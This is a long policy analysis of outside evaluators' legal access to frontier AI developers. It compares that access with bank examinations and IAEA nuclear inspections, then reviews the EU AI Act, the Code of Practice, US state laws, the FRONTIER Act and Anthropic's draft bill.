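Article 40 gives researchers access to a platform's data but not to its offices. American bank examiners can enter banks under a statute, and Amodei had bank supervisors in mind when he described embedded evaluators. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, can enter nuclear plants under treaties. Governments have still halted both kinds of access, and how they did it matters.

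### The right to examine a bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. The law reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations* requires the Comptroller to send examiners to every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. An examiner may look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Frequency of examination of national banks and Federal savings associations* (2023) requires full on-site examinations, generally at least every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition.

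OCC's *Large and Global Financial Institutions* describes a continuous on-site presence of examiners at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. An older OCC handbook explains that the largest banks' operations are too large, and in some cases too global, to examine through occasional visits.

Banks pay for their examinations through compulsory fees. The Comptroller sets the fees, hires the examiners and decides their salaries. The money doesn't count as government funds, so Congress doesn't have to approve it each year. METR refuses money from developers, but the bank system suggests that such money would do less harm if the company paying couldn't choose the evaluator, bargain over the fee or stop paying.

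If a bank's affiliate refuses an examination, the bank can be penalized up to $5,000 a day and can forfeit its charter rights. A large bank could afford that penalty indefinitely, but it could not operate without a charter. If the bank itself refuses, regulators can use other laws to issue orders, impose fines and, in the end, terminate its deposit insurance. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

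Examination reports and ratings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. If a bank has not acted on a report's recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may publish the report after giving 90 days' notice. Outsiders usually learn of a problem when regulators issue a formal enforcement order.

### How embedded AI evaluators compare

| | Bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators |
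|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Statute | An agreement with the developer |
| Who chooses them | The regulator | The developer; OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team |
| What they can see | All the bank's affairs | At Anthropic, nearly what its risk team sees; at OpenAI, what the assignment covers |
| Who pays | The bank, through compulsory fees | METR and Transluce take no fee, but developers supply tokens or computing power |
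| If the company refuses | Orders, fines, loss of charter or insurance | The evaluator can say so publicly |
| What the public learns | Little, short of a formal order | The findings, after redactions |
| Power to order changes | Yes | No |

The main similarity between the two arrangements is that outsiders work inside the company and see its internal records. Unlike OpenAI, which negotiated the scope of Apollo's work with Apollo, a bank can't negotiate the scope of an examination or wait for an agreement to expire.

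AI evaluators are better placed than bank examiners to publish their findings. Bank regulators keep examinations secret partly because news that a bank is weak can start a run that destroys it within days. An AI developer may lose customers over an unfavourable report but is unlikely to collapse that way, so this argument for secrecy is weak for AI.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The company would still choose the evaluator. If banks could choose their examiners, a bank that disliked its examiner could hire a different one the next year.

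Bank supervisors have also long worried about examiners getting too close to the banks they oversee. The OCC has had a resident examiner programme since the 1990s, and it has had to fight the impression that it is too friendly with the largest banks. American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* describes a review for the OCC, led by the former official Jonathan Fiechter with regulators from three other countries. The review recommended moving examiners out of the banks and into shared offices, where they could compare what different banks were doing.

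That suggestion would suit AI evaluators quite well. Someone who has studied monitoring at three developers can tell which one is unusually lax, while a team that has spent a year at one company may come to think the company's habits are normal. Evaluators would have to keep each developer's secrets from its competitors, a problem bank regulators handle with legal duties of confidentiality. American law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from working for a bank they recently supervised.

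### Silicon Valley Bank: access without action

Examiners already knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses when it failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* seven weeks later. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks.

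Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable it was becoming. When they did find problems, they were slow to force the bank to fix them. They started work on an agreement requiring improvements in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day.

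The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also criticised a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence after the weaknesses were clear. Supervisors had ample legal powers, but they needed someone to decide that the evidence was good enough, and a deadline for deciding.

An AI evaluator with perfect access could fail in the same way, and would have no authority to order a repair. Frontier models also change faster than Silicon Valley Bank did, which tripled in size in two years while its supervisors worked through annual reviews. A right of access therefore needs a rule for what happens after a serious finding, such as a deadline for the developer to respond.

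### When the government stops using its own right

The government itself stopped federal consumer-finance supervision in February 2025, without needing any company to refuse an examination. Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2007–2009 financial crisis to supervise banks with more than $10 billion in assets and many nonbank lenders.

President Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, the bureau's acting head on 7 February. The next day Vought ordered staff to stop supervision, and on 10 February he told them to stop all work unless they had written approval for something urgent. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the inspector general for the Federal Reserve and the bureau, found that the orders paused 274 examinations.

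The employees' union sued on 9 February. Within a week a judge approved an order that stopped the bureau from destroying records or dismissing most staff, and on 28 March the judge forbade it to enforce the work stoppage. An appeals court partly reversed the March ruling in April, allowing stop-work orders if the bureau first concluded that they would not interfere with legally required duties. The bureau sent dismissal notices to more than 1,400 people that month, and the judge suspended the notices a day later.

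The lawsuit did much more to protect the staff's jobs than to preserve the examinations. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the law that created the bureau sets no minimum number of examinations. A judge could order the bureau to perform its legal duties, but it was hard to say how much supervision those duties required. By January 2026, managers had let staff resume 14 of the 274 paused examinations. They scheduled 64 for the year, compared with 200 completed in 2024.

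Examinations resumed in the spring. Gillison (2026) reports in *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* that more than half went through a quick review meant for companies with minor lapses at most. Examiners must now read companies a "humility pledge", and a senior examiner warned colleagues of "most unpleasant" consequences if they were too aggressive.

The administration argues that supervision had become too burdensome and that examiners should focus on the main risks. The bureau is supposed to select the companies that pose the highest risk, so the number of clean results is surprising, though some companies may well have deserved theirs. Austin Hinkle, a former lawyer in the bureau's supervision division, told Gillison that either political leaders had chosen the wrong companies or staff were being told to back off.

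As of 1 December 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still had the legal power to conduct examinations but had lost much of its capacity to do so. It had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations, and almost 40% of its staff had left since January 2025, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The bureau did not answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision. A plan to cut its workforce by 67% is still in litigation, and a judge has paused much of the case until the Senate confirms a new director or, failing that, until 4 January 2027.

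A law giving a government body the right to test frontier models could lapse in the same way. The OCC's duty to examine each bank every year or so is better protected, because anyone can tell whether an examination took place. A similar minimum for AI might require testers to examine every new frontier model for a set number of days before release. A director who wanted to stop testing would then have to break the law or ask Congress to change it, though a timid tester could still do a cursory examination.

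### How nuclear inspection works

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. Each must also sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps or uses it, and inspectors check the declaration by counting, weighing and sampling the material.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, this system missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, largely because inspectors went only to places Iraq had declared. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that countries can choose to accept. It requires them to declare more of their activities, including the manufacture of centrifuges for enriching uranium. It also lets inspectors visit other locations, often with 24 hours' notice.

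States can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran removed several of the agency's most experienced ones. The IAEA's board can consider repeated rejections that impede inspection. Transluce would have no similar recourse if OpenAI rejected a member of its team.

IAEA inspectors can't watch every plant, so they leave cameras and tamper-evident seals behind. These give the agency an unbroken record of what happened to the nuclear material between visits, which it calls continuity of knowledge.

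Suppose inspectors count 20 cylinders of uranium in a storeroom and seal the door. If the seal is intact a month later, they can be confident that the same 20 cylinders are inside. Now suppose the state removes the seal and the inspectors' camera for six months. When the inspectors return, they may count 20 cylinders again, but they can't tell from that count, or any later one, whether the plant filled a twenty-first cylinder during the gap and moved it elsewhere.

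Physical evidence can show nuclear inspectors some of what they missed while they lacked access. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. AI evaluators would have less evidence to recover, because copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. An evaluator who returns after a six-month gap could test the model it finds, but an inventory of the company's models would not reveal a copy that had been moved elsewhere or a training run that staff had deleted.

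### North Korea, 2002–2003 and 2009

North Korea froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 deal with the United States, and IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen plants at Yongbyon. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners then stopped supplying fuel oil under the deal. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart the plants, citing the loss of the fuel oil and its need for electricity.

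In December 2002, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, then began removing them itself about ten days later. The inspectors left on 31 December, 19 days after North Korea announced that it would restart its nuclear facilities. On 10 January 2003, it declared its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had begun to withdraw in 1993 and suspended the process a day before the withdrawal took effect.

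Other governments thus had a clear warning. They knew the date on which the inspectors had to stop monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than three and a half years later.

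Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new deal. On 13 April 2009, the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea ordered the inspectors out the next day, and they left on 16 April. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test on 25 May. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since and follows the programme mainly through satellite images, which can show that a reactor is probably running but can't measure the plutonium it makes.

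### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Iran withdrew access in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had left in 2018. Iran's parliament had required this in a law passed days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. The IAEA's cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings and said it would hand them over if the deal was revived.

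This gave Iran something to bargain with. That September, Western powers dropped a plan to rebuke Iran at the IAEA's board after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. The board rebuked Iran in June 2022 over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras. The IAEA could still inspect Iran's declared enrichment plants, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Governments that wanted inspectors to stay had a reason to keep their criticism mild, as does an evaluator that hopes for another contract.

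On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed its enrichment plants. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The law took effect on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left two days later. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to IAEA (2025).

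The recovery did not last. A second war began in February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter before the board's November meeting. The agency has not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

The most serious gap concerns Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said the 440.9 kilograms on record could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but they have not been able to check it since June 2025, so the recorded amount is what Iran had then.

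The IAEA knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant shortly before the 2025 attacks, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has still not let inspectors in. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

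#### Are Iran's reasons good ones?

Iran argues that it can't resume normal inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iranian state media, quotes Iran calling such inspections "materially impracticable". Iran also told the IAEA that it worried about the confidentiality of inspection data, and pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

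The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle exists and that inspectors have long been ready to return. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Iran's fear is reasonable, since two countries have bombed it twice, and reporting where the uranium is could help them choose the next target. But a government building a weapon would also have reason to stay silent, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without an inspection. Inspectors reached Bushehr safely in September, so the danger doesn't rule out every visit. The IAEA has suggested gradual technical steps, which could restore some knowledge without opening every site at once.

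AI evaluators face a milder form of this problem. A developer has less reason to give them access if it thinks their findings will reach thieves, competitors or a hostile government. Strict confidentiality therefore makes access more durable, but it also means the public learns less from the evaluations.

### What the treaties achieved

The treaties made both countries' withdrawals from inspection easy to see, but did not prevent them. Inspectors told a board of 35 governments about missing seals and locked doors, and the board could date each loss of access and identify the material it affected. By contrast, when Anthropic left AISI out of one release, no rule required anyone to report it or explain why.

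Withdrawal also brought penalties, though their severity varied. North Korea faced little penalty in 2003. Iran faced a heavier one in September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections. The three European countries had offered to hold off if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The sanctions haven't brought the inspectors back, but another government considering expelling inspectors has to expect a penalty.

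When a country expels nuclear inspectors, other governments can reasonably infer that the danger has risen, but not how long they have to act. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon almost four years after it expelled inspectors in 2002. Its second test came less than six weeks after it expelled them again in 2009. If a frontier developer suddenly removed its evaluators, rivals and regulators would face the same uncertainty, and would probably have much less time.

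### Who could end access, and what the inspectors kept

The government can stop examining a bank, although the bank can't lawfully end an examination itself. The CFPB's acting director stopped examinations without having to show that supervision was unnecessary or get anyone's agreement. A state can expel the IAEA's inspectors, even where this breaks a treaty, because nobody can make it admit them without using force.

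Banks have no valid grounds for refusing examiners, but a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it judges that extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests". It must still give its reasons to the other members and the Security Council. Iran hasn't left, so its obligations continue and the IAEA can keep demanding access.

Vought's orders halted the CFPB's examinations within two days. North Korea removed nuclear inspectors in 19 days in 2002 and in two days in 2009, and inspectors left Iran nine days after its parliament voted in 2025. The treaty's three-month notice period didn't slow any of these departures, because it applies to withdrawal from the treaty and the inspectors were gone before it could have any effect.

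The CFPB kept its examination files under a court order, so a new director could reopen old cases. The IAEA kept its earlier measurements and samples, its satellite images and its right to report to the board. It can still state how much enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025, but it would have to find and measure the uranium again to learn how much is left.

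## What AI laws now require

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to AI models. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and a bill in Congress would go further than any of them. None of these laws lets an evaluator who has lost access go to court to get it back.

### The European Commission's power to test models

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. These companies must test their models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, can do its own testing, but the Act doesn't oblige companies to use outside testers.

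Article 91 lets the Commission start by demanding a company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to do so.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and must give its reasons and a deadline.

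Depending on what it finds, the Commission can use Article 93 to make the company reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, the servers that host it and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers do, to keep it from learning their questions.

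The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can keep a standing list of them to save time. A company can object that an expert is not qualified or not independent, but the Commission decides.

The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months when it judges the expert's independence. Evaluators with the most experience inside developers may therefore find it hardest to qualify. METR, for example, has worked under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert, and the Commission would have few experts to choose from if they did.

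These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, and the detailed rules followed eight days later. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended other parts of the Act, left Article 92 unchanged. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its right of access. The rules don't require it to announce a request, so an evaluation could be under way without outsiders knowing.

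The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for a set of American organisations, so the Commission might not have been able to demand access to it. The Commission could still have argued that it was entitled to test the weights, because Fable 5.1 uses the same weights and went on general sale. An American export directive would cause a harder problem, because it might force the developer to break either American or European law.

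### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on outside testing than the Act does. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, they agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests.

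A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for failed searches is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could exploit it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The company has to justify the lack of an outside test in its report on the model to the AI Office. The office could reject a weak justification, though probably not before the model's release.

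The Code requires "adequate" access, which depends on the risk and the kind of test. It can include the model's activations and gradients, versions with fewer safeguards, information about training, and enough time for testing. The company may consider the security risks of deeper access. A company and an evaluator could therefore both rely on the Code sincerely and still disagree about white-box access.

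After releasing a model, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find.

To qualify for this safe harbour, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The safe harbour covers only models already on the market, so it doesn't help an evaluator whom a company drops during testing before release.

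By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that leaves the Code must still comply with the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Leaving would also end its specific promises about outside evaluators, which are in the Code but not in the Act.

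### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none could comply by saying so.

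New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote after passing it, now follows the same model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither state requires an independent audit. Both laws require disclosure, but not access for evaluators.

California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises outside testing before every release could break the law by skipping it. But the company may change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. If it dropped the promise a week before a launch, it could wait until about three weeks after the launch to publish either.

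### Illinois will require an audit

Illinois went further in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a large developer there must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's AI safety law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If no audit takes place, the developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

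The auditor checks the developer's compliance and internal controls, so it might confirm that staff followed the published test procedure without testing the model. The developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. It creates no private right of action, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so an auditor could not use it to sue. The law had broad support, passing the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

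### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It has the strongest rules on outside access of any American measure so far. OpenAI has backed its requirement for independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill's prospects are uncertain. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

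The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require annual outside audits of whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. This would apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their safety measures are good enough.

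A verifier's work would be continuous and cover models the developer uses only internally. On request, the developer would have to give the verifier "timely access" to unredacted documents, staff and systems. Security rules would have to be narrowly tailored, so a developer could insist that the verifier read monitoring records in a monitored room but could not withhold them altogether.

The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad report. Each report would have to describe any material limit on access. The developer could redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive information from the public version, but would have to explain its redactions. If the federal attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction too broad, a Commerce official would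 have to review the redaction within 30 days.

The bill has a serious gap, though. The developer would choose its verifier, and the section on verifiers has no rule about dismissing one. A company that disliked a draft report could apparently switch to another licensed organisation, as long as it was never without a verifier. The bill would discourage this if it required a dismissed verifier to send its unfinished findings to the Commerce Department, along with the developer's reasons for the dismissal.

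The bill would also take years to have much effect. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier once the department had licensed one with spare capacity. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the department granted that first licence on the last of the 180 days, developers could wait until the end of June 2028 to hire a verifier.

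The bill would override the three state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would replace Illinois's audit duty with a stronger federal one. If Congress later weakened the federal rules, the states could not make up for it with their own rules without its permission. A June draft by the same two lead sponsors would have limited the override to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

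### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It too would require independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill.

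The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that nobody would license the evaluators. They could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

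Bullock's worry is well founded, because a developer that can choose among evaluators who certify themselves may never hire a demanding one, and then it won't need to withdraw anyone's access. But the government could use licensing to exclude evaluators it dislikes, and some White House officials already distrust the existing ones. Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after being targeted by a "capricious executive branch."

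The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to revoke a licence on certain grounds, such as misleading plans, loss of independence or outdated methods. Some of these grounds are broad enough for a hostile official to misuse. A licensing panel whose members the government couldn't easily dismiss would be safer than a single official or no licensing.

The draft would also override state laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. In June, Anthropic had wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). After safety advocates criticized the draft's wording on state laws, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called it "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

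### If a developer ends access a week before release

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in the United States and Europe on 8 February 2027. On 1 February, halfway through an outside evaluator's test, it closes the evaluator's accounts without giving a reason. The developer has signed the EU's Code and is large enough to be covered by every law and bill discussed here. For Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the same events happen after their rules have taken effect.

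| Law or bill | Who can object, and to whom | How soon access could resume |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The evaluator can write to the AI Office, but has no formal right to complain | No fixed deadline, and the access would belong to the Commission |
| Code of Practice | The evaluator can tell the AI Office that the company broke its promise | Perhaps after release, if the company accepts its application |
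| California and New York | The state's attorney general can act on a false disclosure or a broken framework | The company never has to restore it |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The attorney general can act if the yearly audit doesn't take place | The company can hire another auditor instead |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier can refer the case to the federal attorney general and participating states | Perhaps within days, if a court agrees to act urgently |

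In Europe, a company that builds products on the model has a formal right to complain about a breach of the AI Act, but the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator could still alert the AI Office or the scientific panel. The office would then have to consult the board, the Commission would have to make a formal request, and the developer would get time to comply and could ask for an extension. These steps would probably take more than a week.

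Even if the Commission got access, the excluded evaluator would regain access only if the Commission appointed it as an expert, and its recent contract with the developer would count against its appointment. A fine would take even longer, because the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

The Commission's one faster option is to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. Closing an evaluator's accounts would probably not justify such measures by itself. The Commission would have a much stronger case if the evaluator had already found that the model gave usable help with a biological weapon.

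Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier could refer the developer's refusal to the federal attorney general and to any state attorney general who had opted in. Either could ask a court to order the developer to restore access, and could seek up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The money alone would hardly deter a company with more than $5 billion in revenue, since a week's delay would cost it up to $7 million for one violation. A court order would matter much more, because the developer could not simply pay to ignore it.

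State attorneys general could sue, which would help if the federal government sided with the developer. But a state's case would have to pause if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation, so an administration that wanted to protect a developer could delay the state's case by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

The developer might also avoid a court order by hiring another licensed verifier on 2 February. The new verifier would need weeks to learn the company's systems, and the model would go on sale in the meantime, because the bill doesn't require a finished assessment before release.

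### Objections from developers

Security is the most serious objection to compulsory access. A developer that must show its weights or training records to outsiders can't refuse an evaluator whose security it distrusts, and even AISI lost control of a test in July. The EU's power to switch off logging adds to the risk, since the logs might help identify a thief. The Commission has to check an expert's security before appointing them and may switch off logging only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A good compromise would be for a third party to keep the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

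Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act's smaller category starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, so even three of the $1 million audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost 0.3% of that. The larger burden may be on senior engineers, who have to spend time explaining their systems to the auditors when they could be improving them.

Few evaluators are qualified, and a law that required continuous assessment of every large developer would quickly occupy them all. Both the Code and the FRONTIER Act allow for this shortage. The Code excuses a company that can't find an evaluator, and the bill would delay a company's duty until a licensed verifier has capacity. The bill would also have Congress's auditors report on the market every year. Guaranteed demand should attract more evaluators, but some of the new ones will be inexperienced.

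Developers also worry that evaluations will delay releases. The American laws avoid this by not requiring an evaluator's approval before release, and an evaluator who works at the company all year need not hold up a launch. But this means a developer can release a model before anyone outside has finished testing it. A minimum testing period would fix that but delay releases. The delay would be easier to justify for a model with dangerous new abilities than for a small update.

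Finally, developers dislike following different rules in different states. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of "an emerging patchwork". A single federal standard would save developers work, which is a good reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't justify replacing state audits with a weaker federal version.

### A regulator's right and an evaluator's right

The EU gives the right of access to the Commission, which can let experts use it. The Commission can demand employee-level access even from a company that has refused everyone else, and it can impose substantial fines. A developer can't end the evaluation by closing an account or letting a contract expire.

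However, Article 92 lets the Commission decide whether to evaluate a model, and American pressure over digital rules gives it a reason to be careful with American companies. The same kind of discretion allowed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop its examinations in 2025 while its legal powers remained intact. The Commission's experts must also keep confidential information secret, and the detailed rules give them no right to publish their findings.

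An independent evaluator with its own right of access could act when a regulator was unwilling, and could tell the public what it found. Somebody would have to decide which evaluators qualified, since a right open to anyone would let competitors and spies demand a frontier model's weights. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers apply to a regulator for platform data, offers a way to choose them, but its procedure is far too slow for AI models.

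The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving evaluators a right of access, but its verifiers would depend on the developer to hire them, the Commerce Department to license them and an attorney general to enforce their access. Letting a verifier ask a court for an urgent order restoring its access until the dispute was settled would be a small change that would help a great deal. Companies would object that this invites lawsuits, but only a few organisations would have licences, and the judge would need to decide only whether the developer had a sound security reason for cutting off access.

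### Who could end access, and what evaluators would keep

The Commission can dismiss one of its experts, but the company being tested cannot. In California and New York, the developer can still end any evaluator's access. In Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to use an auditor but could replace the one it had. The Commerce Department could also end a verifier's work by revoking its licence.

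The Commission may dismiss an expert if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence, if the expert protects confidential information poorly, or if the company clearly proves that the expert never met the legal criteria. These grounds do not include an unwelcome finding. The American state laws do not require grounds for ending an evaluator's access, and the FRONTIER Act would not require grounds for changing verifiers.

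A developer could disable an evaluator's accounts within minutes under any of these laws, but they differ in how soon someone could force the developer to reverse that decision. An American court could force a reversal in days under the FRONTIER Act, while the Commission would probably need at least weeks. California's and New York's laws provide no way to force one.

Even within the FRONTIER Act, some evaluators could keep more evidence than others. A verifier would have to keep its unredacted report and the supporting material for at least five years, so a developer could not get rid of the evidence by dismissing the verifier. But the developer could forbid its compliance auditor to copy or keep anything, which might leave the auditor with little more than its report.

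## Contract terms that would make withdrawal harder

Until a law lets evaluators regain access, their main protection is the contract they can negotiate with a developer. It could set how long access lasts, the grounds for ending it and what the evaluator may publish afterwards. The known terms at Anthropic and OpenAI cover publication in some detail but barely cover how access ends, and the evaluators' own standard has much the same gap.

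### What AEF-1 asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, released the standard AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard combines minimum conditions with a checklist that evaluators complete to show readers how they worked. For independence, it requires that the developer has not had "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor owning shares in the evaluator, or staff on the evaluation also working for the developer.

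The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that companies should adopt more widely, and sets out fuller demands on access and publication. The Forum wants embedded evaluators to have the same access to relevant systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk to staff one-on-one and go straight to the company's board. It also wants them to be free to publish their evidence after a time-limited review, in which the company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

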